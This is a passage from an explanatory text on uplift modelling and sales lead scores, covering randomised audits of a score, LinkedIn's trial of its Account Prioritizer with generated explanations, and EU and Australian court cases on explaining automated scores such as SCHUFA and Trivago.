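| Contact nobody | 3.905% |

The old rule was therefore about 1.5 per cent better than contacting nobody and slightly better than contacting everyone. A risk score can be useful even when another way of choosing whom to contact would work much better.

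However, the size of the new policy's advantage is hard to believe. If the figures refer to all customers and 80 per cent would have stayed without any contact, the messages would have to stop 48 of every 100 recipients from leaving. The estimate may be too high because the policy picks the customers who appeared most responsive, or the figures may refer to a smaller group.

Larger samples make such estimates more reliable. In *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023) studied reminders to renew financial aid applications, sent to randomly chosen students at community colleges in New York. The two experiments, in 2017 and 2018, covered over 53,000 students. In 2017 the reminders raised the share who applied on time from 37 to 43 per cent.

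The best rule prioritised students with an intermediate chance of applying. Choosing those most likely to apply also worked well, but choosing those least likely to apply did very poorly. The study estimates that using its preferred rule to remind half the students would achieve about 75 per cent of the benefit of reminding all of them, compared with 50 per cent on average for a random half.

The simplest successful model assumed that a reminder adds the same amount to everyone's log-odds. If that amount were 0.5, the uplift would be largest in the middle:

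| Chance without contact | Chance with contact | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.3% | 1.3 points |
| 20% | 29.2% | 9.2 points |
| 50% | 62.2% | 12.2 points |
| 95% | 96.9% | 1.9 points |

This is a good argument for ordinary lead scores. Most leads have well under a 50 per cent chance of buying, and in that range a higher chance goes with a higher uplift. If sales calls worked as the reminders did, it would make sense to call the highest-scored leads first. But the argument holds only if the score reflects the chance of buying without a call, and a score trained on sales records also reflects which leads the sellers called.

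Athey and colleagues also found that the simple model chose students better than a causal forest did, because the forest's estimates were noisy. If a company has less data than the study had, a complex uplift model may not beat its existing score.

Uplift may also be the wrong target if customers differ in value. If a large customer brings in ten times as much profit as a small one, a call that raises the large customer's chance of staying by 2 points is worth more than one that raises the small customer's chance by 10 points. *Managing Churn to Maximize Profits* ranks customers by the profit an intervention would add after its cost. In two field experiments, campaigns using this approach were significantly more profitable than those using competing models.

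An estimate from one campaign may not hold for the next. *Learning from Many Experiments* (Ebbes, Ascarza and Netzer, 2026) analyses many randomised campaigns together and separates how much of the difference in response comes from the customer, the campaign's design and its timing. A group of leads that ignores an email in August might respond to a phone call in October, so a trial of the email is little evidence of whether to phone them.

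### Random contact as an audit

A company can use the same principle to audit a lead score. It calls a random share of low-scored leads and doesn't call a random share of high-scored ones, then compares the four groups (low-scored and high-scored leads, called and not called). The table shows two possible results. The first company is from the retailer example, and the second has identical sales records but calls every lead. The second company's rates without a call are invented.

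| | Bought after a call | Bought without a call | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| First company, high scores | 20% | 2% | 18 points |
| First company, low scores | 20% | 2% | 18 points |
| Second company, high scores | 16.4% | 4% | 12.4 points |
| Second company, low scores | 3.8% | 2% | 1.8 points |

The same score is useless for choosing whom to call at the first company but valuable at the second, and no one could have discovered this difference by inspecting the model.

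The sellers' behaviour can bias the comparison. If they can see the scores, they may try harder with high-scored leads, so the result would partly measure their effort. Hiding the test leads' scores avoids this. Sellers may also skip a low-scored lead they were supposed to call. The analyst should still count that lead in its randomly assigned group, because dropping it would leave only the low-scored leads that sellers found promising.

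The number of leads needed depends on how small a difference the company wants to detect. For buying rates of p₁ and p₂, each group needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. A trial needs about 6,700 leads in each group to tell 4 per cent from 5 per cent, but only about 45 to tell 2 per cent from 20 per cent. The formula is rough for groups as small as 45.

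Comparing two uplifts takes more leads than measuring one. If buying rates are around 4 or 5 per cent in all four groups, detecting a one-percentage-point difference between the uplift of high-scored and low-scored leads takes roughly 13,000 leads per group. Many companies that sell to other businesses never have that many. With 100 leads per group, a company could reliably detect a rise from 4 to about 16 per cent, but not a smaller one.

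An analyst can also use the trial results to calculate uplift separately for retailers, northern leads or any other group that looked suspicious in an earlier inspection. An outcome model trained on randomly contacted leads would avoid the blind spot of one trained on ordinary sales records.

### What the audit costs

A sales manager will object to leaving good leads alone and calling bad ones. Haupt and colleagues take the objection seriously and note that customers may also see random contact as worse service.

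The audit loses more sales when the score is better. Moving a call from a high-scored lead to a low-scored one reduces sales, on average, by the difference between their uplifts. At the first company in the table this difference is zero, so moving calls would lose no sales. At the second it is 10.6 points, so moving 45 calls would lose about five sales.

A company can also leave fewer leads uncalled by comparing a small uncalled group with a much larger called one. In the example of 4 and 5 per cent, it could leave about 3,400 leads uncalled if it called nine times as many. The trial's total size rises from about 13,500 leads to 34,000, but most of them get a call they would have received anyway. In ten of the eleven marketing datasets that Haupt and colleagues list, the contacted group was larger, by a factor of up to 17.

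They propose letting the score influence the random choice. A computer gives leads with the lowest scores a 5 per cent chance of contact and those with the highest scores a 95 per cent chance, with steps in between. No lead has a chance of 0 or 100 per cent, so every kind of lead can end up in either group.

The analyst then has to correct for the uneven chances. Each lead's outcome counts in inverse proportion to the chance of what happened to that lead. With *e* as the chance of contact, *Y* as 1 for a sale and 0 otherwise, and *N* leads in all, the average uplift is

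(1/*N*) × [Σ *Y*/*e* over contacted leads − Σ *Y*/(1 − *e*) over the others]

A lead with a 20 per cent chance of contact therefore counts five times if the company contacts it and 1.25 times if not.

Suppose the second company has 1,000 high-scored leads with an 80 per cent chance of a call and 1,000 low-scored leads with a 20 per cent chance. In a plain comparison, 13.9 per cent of called leads bought, against 2.4 per cent of the rest, a difference of 11.5 points. Much of this difference arises because the called group has a larger share of high-scored leads. The weighted formula gives 7.1 points, which is the true average of 12.4 and 1.8.

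Haupt and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation based on the Portuguese bank's data, with invented effects of contact that averaged 5 points:

| How the company chooses whom to contact | Share contacted | Conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 10.9% |
| At random, equal chances | 50% | 13.5% |
| At random, chances rising with the score | 50% | 14.3% |
| At random, two thirds of clients | 67% | 14.3% |
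| Everybody | 100% | 16.0% |

They calculated that using the score to set each client's chance of being contacted achieved the same conversion as contacting two thirds of clients at random, with 24 per cent fewer contacts. However, the uplift estimate was less certain because a few clients with unusual assignments carry a lot of weight in it.

The saving depends on an assumption that favours the method, which is that the score estimates uplift with only moderate error, as it did in the simulation. A company that runs the audit because it doubts its score can't assume this, and the saving would disappear if the score were unrelated to uplift.

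### LinkedIn's Account Prioritizer

LinkedIn, which sells recruitment and training products to companies, is one of the few companies to have published a randomised trial of a score that comes with explanations. *Unlocking Sales Growth* (Jena, Yang and Tan, 2023) describes a tool for LinkedIn sellers who look after existing customers. Each seller has anywhere from five to more than 60 accounts. The tool uses boosted trees to predict how much more or less each account will spend when its contract comes up for renewal, then ranks the accounts.

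In the trial, each seller saw scores and explanations for a random half of their accounts and nothing for the other half. Each group had about 4,500 accounts, matched on size, region and type of customer, and the trial lasted six months. The ratio of actual renewal bookings to the account's target was 8.08 per cent higher in the group with scores.

This figure includes only the accounts of sellers who opened the tool at least once. The comparison is still fair for those sellers, since each had accounts in both groups. It doesn't show what the tool would do for sellers who ignored it, and the article gives no margin of error.

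Splitting each seller's accounts between the two groups also weakens the design, because sellers have limited time and may spend more of it on accounts with a score by spending less on accounts without one. If bookings rose by 3.9 per cent in one group and fell by 3.9 per cent in the other, the difference would be about 8 per cent although total sales hadn't changed. LinkedIn's real gain could therefore be anywhere from nothing to the full 8.08 per cent, or outside that range, since the margin of error is unknown.

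Randomly choosing which sellers got the tool would have avoided most of this problem. LinkedIn decided against that because sellers' pay depends on their results. A randomized trial would also have needed many sellers, since a few very good ones in either group could determine the outcome.

The trial can't separate the effect of the score from that of the explanation, because every account had both or neither. A third group with only scores would have made this possible. The text beside a score also collected facts that sellers used to look up in several places. One seller praised the tool for cutting the time spent researching accounts, a benefit that would remain even if the facts had nothing to do with the score.

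### What the sellers read

LinkedIn added explanations because sellers in a focus group wanted to know the reasons for a score and check them against what they already knew. The company's program CrystalCandle generated the explanations.

The program started with each input's importance for that account, taken from SHAP or a similar method. It grouped related inputs, so that the job views from two months became "views per job". A template then turned each group into a sentence stating how the figure had changed, and the program gave that sentence the importance of the group's most important input. When several sentences had similar content, it kept only the one with the highest importance. It then joined the remaining sentences by category.

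The program could also reweight the sentences so that reasons sellers could act on came first. Sellers might welcome this when preparing for a sales call, but the order of the list then didn't reliably show how much each reason had affected the score. If the model relied mainly on the size of the customer's industry and slightly on a drop in job views, the list could still put job views first.

Even without reweighting, the order of the sentences could mislead. Suppose one sentence covers a single input with an importance of 5, and another covers four inputs that each have an importance of 4 and push the score in the same direction. The first sentence ranks higher, although the four inputs together moved the score about three times as much.

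The sentences also leave out how the model used the facts. Jena and colleagues show a mock-up in which the reasons an account is "very likely" to spend more include 240 new employees and 113 departures. A seller can't tell from the text whether the departures raised the score because the customer would need to replace people, or whether the model used them in some other way. The seller can easily think of a plausible explanation and assume it is the model's.

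An auditor who received only these sentences would have trouble finding an unstated rule. LinkedIn used a form of target encoding for some categories. If the model had learned a false rule from a category with few accounts, the sentence would name the category but not show that the rule came from a handful of old deals.

### Sellers who used the tool more often

Once every seller had access, LinkedIn could not run another randomised trial, so it compared sellers by how often they used the tool. It matched 280 occasional users who became regular users, meaning they were active in at least four months of a year, with 596 who remained occasional users. Renewal growth was 20.4 per cent higher among the regular users.

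The researchers matched the two groups on region, account size, spending and the seller's time in the job, among other things. They also checked that both groups had similar results in the six months before the change. That rules out some obvious explanations, such as regular users having always been better sellers.

But the sellers chose to use the tool more. Someone who becomes more ambitious, or gets a manager who insists on careful planning, may open the tool more often and also sell more for reasons unrelated to it. A check of earlier results can't detect a difference that begins at the same time as the change in use. The 20.4 per cent figure is therefore weaker evidence than the 8.08 per cent figure. Jena and colleagues treat the 20.4 per cent figure as further support for regular use.

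### Forecasts revised after a discussion

The field study by Bohanec and colleagues followed a company that used a model and its explanations in monthly sales forecasts for 16 months. The standard fields in the company's customer database had little predictive value, so the team added new ones, such as whether the client had confirmed a budget. The final dataset contained 448 sales opportunities, about half of them won.

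The team chose a random forest, which predicted 78.2 per cent of outcomes correctly over 30 random splits of the data. Naive Bayes, a simpler method that treats each feature as a separate piece of evidence, reached 77.7 per cent. Each test used about 90 opportunities, so the difference was less than half a deal per test. The company could have used naive Bayes, whose predictions people can interpret directly, with almost no loss of accuracy, instead of explaining a forest with EXPLAIN and IME.

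At the start of each month, the sellers predicted which deals would close by the end of it. An outside consultant, who was one of the researchers, then made his own forecasts using the model and its explanations. The sellers saw both and could revise theirs. For March 2017 the results were:

| Forecast | Correct |
|---|---|
| Sellers' first forecast | 17% |
| Consultant with the model | 43% |
| Sellers' revised forecast | 65% |

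The sellers ended up well ahead of the consultant, which suggests that they combined the model's output with information it lacked. Their revised forecasts were also better than his in most months. This gives some support to the idea that people can use explanations to question a model's output instead of simply following it.

There was no control group, so the explanations may have contributed little. The sellers also received the model's predictions and a second opinion from the consultant, and they had to reconsider each deal. Their first forecasts were usually too optimistic, and many deals they expected to close slipped into later months, so any reminder to be more cautious might have helped. A better test would have shown sellers the predictions alone for some randomly chosen deals and the predictions with explanations for others.

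The percentages also come from a single month, March 2017, chosen as an example in the article. A company of this size probably has few deals in any month, so the percentages can vary widely. The study measured the accuracy of forecasts, which can improve without any increase in sales, as when a seller correctly predicts that a deal will fail.

Another difficulty, which Bohanec and colleagues acknowledge, is that sellers entered the model's inputs themselves, so the inputs included their misperceptions. An explanation that cites "client has confirmed the budget" may just repeat a seller's optimistic guess as a reason to believe the forecast.

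Sellers sometimes judge leads better than a model does. Yan and colleagues compared their regression with sellers' own ratings in eight regions in early 2014. The model ranked leads better in six of them, but the sellers did better in North America and in Central and Eastern Europe. The comparison tested prediction, so it doesn't show whether either ranking would have led to better decisions about whom to call.

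### Claims about win rates and understanding

Murphy, Bachvarov and Cotlearova (2025), in *From gut feel to smart prioritisation*, describe a scoring project at a manufacturer that sells to other businesses. They stress using readable models, introducing them gradually and involving the sales team, and they conclude that scoring can increase win rates even with imperfect data. Their conclusion rests on a case study, and Murphy co-founded an analytics company, so anyone buying a scoring system should ask what the manufacturer's win rate would have been without the score.

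A buyer should also ask for the number of sales, because the win rate can rise while sales fall. Suppose a team wins 20 of 100 opportunities. It then drops the 40 with the lowest scores, two of which it would have won. Its win rate rises from 20 to 30 per cent, but its sales fall from 20 to 18. The team makes up the two lost sales only if its sellers use the time they save to win at least two other deals.

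Other studies test whether people understand an explanation. In *Why Does My Model Fail?* (2020), 75 people examined large errors in a model of retail sales. Some saw explanations that showed general trends and which input values would have led to a reasonable forecast. This group answered 81.1 per cent of factual questions about the predictions correctly, and understood the reasons for the errors significantly better than a control group. The study had the comparison that Bohanec and colleagues lacked, but it measured understanding rather than sales. In *Explanation Interfaces for Sales Forecasting* (2022), Fahse, Blohm and colleagues used data from a Swiss bakery chain to design explanations for people without technical training, and reported an early evaluation of the design.

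If LinkedIn's templates were replaced with text from a language model, the fluent wording could persuade sellers to follow a score even if the reasons were wrong. To measure the effect of the wording separately, a trial would need to show some sellers the templates and others the new text, with the same scores and underlying reasons. Adding a few deliberately wrong scores would show whether the new text made sellers too trusting.

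### Why a gain in sales does not explain the rule

A trial compares results with and without a score, so it can show that the score works even if the company doesn't know the score's criteria. Some of the gain may not depend on those criteria. If sellers had been spreading their time too thinly over all their accounts, a list in random order could help by making them concentrate on a few. To test this, a company would have to compare its score with a random list of the same length. LinkedIn considered showing distorted scores to its control group, but thought that leaving the scores out was fairer to the sellers.

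A rule can also raise sales even if the company would reject it on learning of it. A score might favour a region where people respond well to calls and so give members of an ethnic group fewer offers. In the trial, the extra sales would still count as a success.

A gain in sales also doesn't show whether the rule will keep working. In the trade fair example, a trial could have found the same gain for both models without revealing that one of them would fail once the company stopped going to fairs.

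## Court cases: what scored customers and regulators can have explained

A company can study its own score with any of the methods described so far, but a customer rejected because of that score depends on what the law makes the company explain. In the EU, the main sources of this law are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and two judgments on credit scores from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

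### When a score is itself a decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that scores consumers on how likely they are to pay. After receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a lender refused a loan to a woman identified in the judgment as OQ. She asked SCHUFA what information it held about her. The company told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

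If that defence had worked, OQ would have had no right to more information from SCHUFA. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Only someone subject to such a decision is entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The CJEU (2023) held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks refuse almost every applicant whose score is too low. The CJEU also noted that the credit agency SCHUFA's reading would leave nobody to explain the score, because the agency would have no duty to do so and the bank generally would not have the information.

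Article 22 therefore prohibits such scoring unless a contract makes it necessary, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises it with suitable safeguards. The judges left it to the German court to decide whether Germany has such a law. The only candidate law requires proof, by a recognised statistical method, that the data behind a score are relevant to the behaviour it predicts. It also forbids scores based only on addresses. Many unwanted rules could pass both tests, since a proxy predicts the outcome in the records, and a score based on address and age isn't based only on addresses.

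### The refused phone contract

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) deals with what a scoring company has to explain to the person it scored. A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her credit standing as too low. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". An Austrian court found this explanation insufficient in 2019. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce that ruling, decided that Dun & Bradstreet had done enough, although the company had told CK nothing more.

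CK challenged the city's decision before a Vienna court, which appointed an expert to work out what information the company had to give her. The expert said this included her data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information she was given. She had reason to check, because the information she had already received suggested that her credit was very good, while the phone operator had received the opposite result.

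The CJEU held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Dun & Bradstreet must give it in a concise and intelligible form, so that she can understand the decision well enough to contest it. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed account of every step meets this standard. If the Vienna court confirms that the real result differed from the one CK was given, the company must also explain the difference.

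The judges added that a company still has the duty even when the calculation is complicated. A company that doesn't know which unstated rules its model has learned will therefore have to find out before it can answer.

### Which explanations would be enough

The judges named one kind of explanation that a national court could accept, which is to tell the customer how far a change in her data would have changed the result. This is close to the counterfactual explanations described earlier, and the table compares it with other methods. The table's first two answers and its last come from the Austrian case, and the others are inferences from the standard the judges set.

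| What the company gives the customer | Would it be enough? |
|---|---|
| The full formula, or every split in a set of boosted trees | No, not by itself |
| "We gave your data equal weighting" | No |
| A short points table with her own values filled in | Probably, if the table produced the score |
| Shapley values for her score | Doubtful without the comparison group and a plain account of what the numbers mean |
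| Reasons from a mimic model or a language model | Only if they match what the scoring model did |
| The changes in her data that would have altered the result | A national court could accept this |

Counterfactuals give the company some choice about what to reveal. Suppose an applicant needs 60 points and has 52. With three more years at the same address she would have 61, and with a postcode in the next district she would have 66. The company could truthfully mention the three years and leave out the postcode. An honest answer would list both, but still wouldn't show whether people in her district default more often or the company only keeps worse records there.

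The explanation also has to be true, and CK could hardly have checked hers on her own. The expert proposed showing her other people's scores, but the CJEU did not adopt that plan. Those scores are personal data too, so a company that objects to disclosing them must give them to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

### Scores that fall outside these rules

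Article 22 of the GDPR does not cover most lead scores. The GDPR protects people, so a company that ranks low on a call list has no claim under it. The name and website visits of a person who works there are personal data, but missing a sales call would rarely affect that person significantly. Article 22 more clearly covers scores that decide whether someone can get a loan or a phone contract. It may still apply when an employee approves each result, since SCHUFA's clients also made the final decision themselves.

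The EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction. Its list of high-risk uses includes assessing individuals' creditworthiness, except to detect fraud, and assessing risk or setting prices for individuals' life and health insurance. The list does not include ranking companies as sales leads. Once the duties for high-risk systems apply, they also cover how the builders chose and checked the training data, which an explanation of one refusal may not mention.

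In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people to the specific reasons a lender refused them a loan. A list of the factors that most lowered the score can give those reasons without telling the applicant what would have changed the result.

### A criterion the builders knew about

Regulators can also act when a company misdescribes its ranking. Trivago, a website that compares hotel prices, showed offers from several booking sites for each hotel and displayed one, the top offer, in large green type. Booking sites bid against each other on the fee they would pay Trivago for each click. Australia's consumer regulator, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), argued that customers believed the top offer was the cheapest or otherwise the best, when Trivago had relied heavily on the fee to select it.

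In *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V* (2020), the Federal Court of Australia considered an algorithm that scored each offer mainly on the price of the room and the fee. Trivago displayed the highest-scoring offer as the top offer. The top offer cost more than the cheapest one in 66.8 per cent of listings, but was within 10 per cent of the cheapest in 88.7 per cent. The 66.8 per cent includes listings where Trivago had filtered out cheaper offers, so customers could not always have found them on the site.

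The people who built the ranking knew about this criterion, unlike the retailer rule, because they had put the fee into the formula themselves. At first the website didn't mention it. From October 2017, users who hovered over an information button saw a text that listed payments from booking sites among several factors, and in April 2019 Trivago added the words "How payments to us affect ranking". The court still found that the display of the top offer had misled customers for the whole period, from December 2016 to September 2019.

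Position on the page mattered a great deal. In the first 13 months, users clicked on a top offer in about 20 million sessions and on an offer in the fold-out list of further deals in 1.4 million.

### Two experts, two answers

Each side called a computer scientist, and the two disagreed about how important the fee was. Both worked on data from three dates and four cities. Bajanov, for the ACCC, trained gradient-boosted trees to predict which offer would come top. Parkes, for Trivago, used the algorithm's real weights, changed the inputs and recorded which offer then came top.

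| Share of importance | Bajanov | Parkes |
|---|---|---|
| Fee per click | 52.9–59.2% | 33.8–44.8% |
| Price of the room | 0.7–1.0% | 45.5–60.0% |

Both sets of figures can be right. Suppose an offer loses one point for every dollar of the room price and gains ten points for every dollar of the fee:

| | Price | Fee | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site A | $200 | $1.00 | −190 |
| Site B | $201 | $1.50 | −186 |
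| Site C | $202 | $2.00 | −182 |

The most expensive offer wins because its site pays the highest fee. If most listings look like this, the fee predicts nearly every winner and the price predicts almost nothing, as Bajanov found. But if Site C raised its price by $10, it would drop to last place, so the ranking is sensitive to price, as Parkes found. Booking sites keep their prices close together because an offer that costs much more than the others has little chance, so the fee determines which one wins.

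Bajanov had also estimated what influenced the score itself, and price came first. He attributed the difference to the many offers that have no chance of winning, since whatever drives their scores has no effect on the top place. Explaining the score rather than the rank therefore changed the order of the two main criteria.

The judge decided he did not have to choose between the methods, because they measured different things and both results were useful. Even by Parkes's figures, the fee was the second most important factor. The experts also agreed that a difference in fees was the best explanation when a more expensive offer beat the cheapest one.

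Parkes then argued that the fee was, in effect, a proxy for quality, because a booking site might bid more for an offer it expects customers to like. He compared 85 top offers with the cheapest displayed offer for the same hotel. Where differences in extras such as free cancellation or breakfast were statistically significant, they favoured the top offers. The judge did not accept the argument, because neither expert knew how booking sites set their bids and Parkes had not estimated what the extras were worth. On appeal, the Federal Court of Australia agreed that the evidence did not support his inference about quality.

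Even with access to the algorithm, neither expert could see how Trivago calculated one input, a score for each booking site's landing page. Trivago adjusted the fees by a factor that depended heavily on this score. It had told booking sites and the regulator that the score measured the page's quality for users, but it called no employee to give evidence, and the judge refused to take the description on trust. The same standard is sensible for any audit that relies on a vendor's documents.

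In 2022 the court ordered Trivago to pay A$44.7 million in penalties. The ACCC had asked for at least A$90 million, and Trivago had proposed no more than A$15 million (RNZ, 2022). The ACCC's *Trivago to pay $44.7 million in penalties for misleading consumers* reports that Trivago admitted earning about A$58 million from clicks on offers that were not the cheapest. Customers overpaid booking sites by about A$38 million as a result. The court also barred Trivago for five years from presenting an offer as the top one unless it is the cheapest or has some other advantage over the rest (Piper Alderman, *Trivago to pay $44.7 million in penalties for misleading consumers*), an order Trivago can follow without publishing its formula.

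### The case for secrecy

Companies have good reason to keep a score's criteria secret, because a rival who had the formula could copy years of work. EU law protects information as a trade secret if it is not generally known, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret.

The CJEU accepts that a company's interest in protecting trade secrets can limit what a customer receives, but it requires a decision in each case. It held that EU law does not allow an Austrian law that, as a rule, excluded access wherever it would reveal a trade secret. The company has to show the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. Such an arrangement can work. In Trivago's trial, the experts discussed the algorithm in closed court, and the published judgment still gives their main results.

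Companies also worry that people will game a score once they know what raises it. How serious this is depends on the criterion. If a lead score adds points for visiting the price page, anyone can collect them in a minute, and the visits no longer indicate interest. But a lender should welcome people paying off their debts to raise their credit score. The argument for secrecy is therefore strongest for signals that take little effort to produce, which are also the most likely to be poor proxies.

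An explanation to one customer reveals little about the scoring model, but someone who collected several thousand counterfactuals could use them to train a mimic model. This is a reason to give customers less than the whole scoring model, but it doesn't justify withholding it from an authority, which isn't applying for a loan and has a duty of confidentiality.

### What the parties ask about

In the two European cases, the CJEU interpreted the law without examining either scoring model. As the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) explains, the court does not decide the underlying dispute, so both cases went back to national courts. The process is also slow enough that a company may have replaced its model several times before the ruling. OQ complained to the data protection authority in October 2018 and waited more than five years for the ruling that her score could count as a decision.

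The Australian court examined the workings of a ranking in much more depth, but only as far as the dispute required. Trivago had a second algorithm that decided the order in which hotels appeared, but the judge set it aside because the ACCC had not complained about that order. Even when a court could obtain the evidence for a wider audit, it may have no reason to carry one out.

Cases also start with someone who knows that something went wrong. CK knew that the phone operator had refused her. A customer left out of a discount campaign because of a score, or a firm that no seller calls, receives no refusal to challenge in court.
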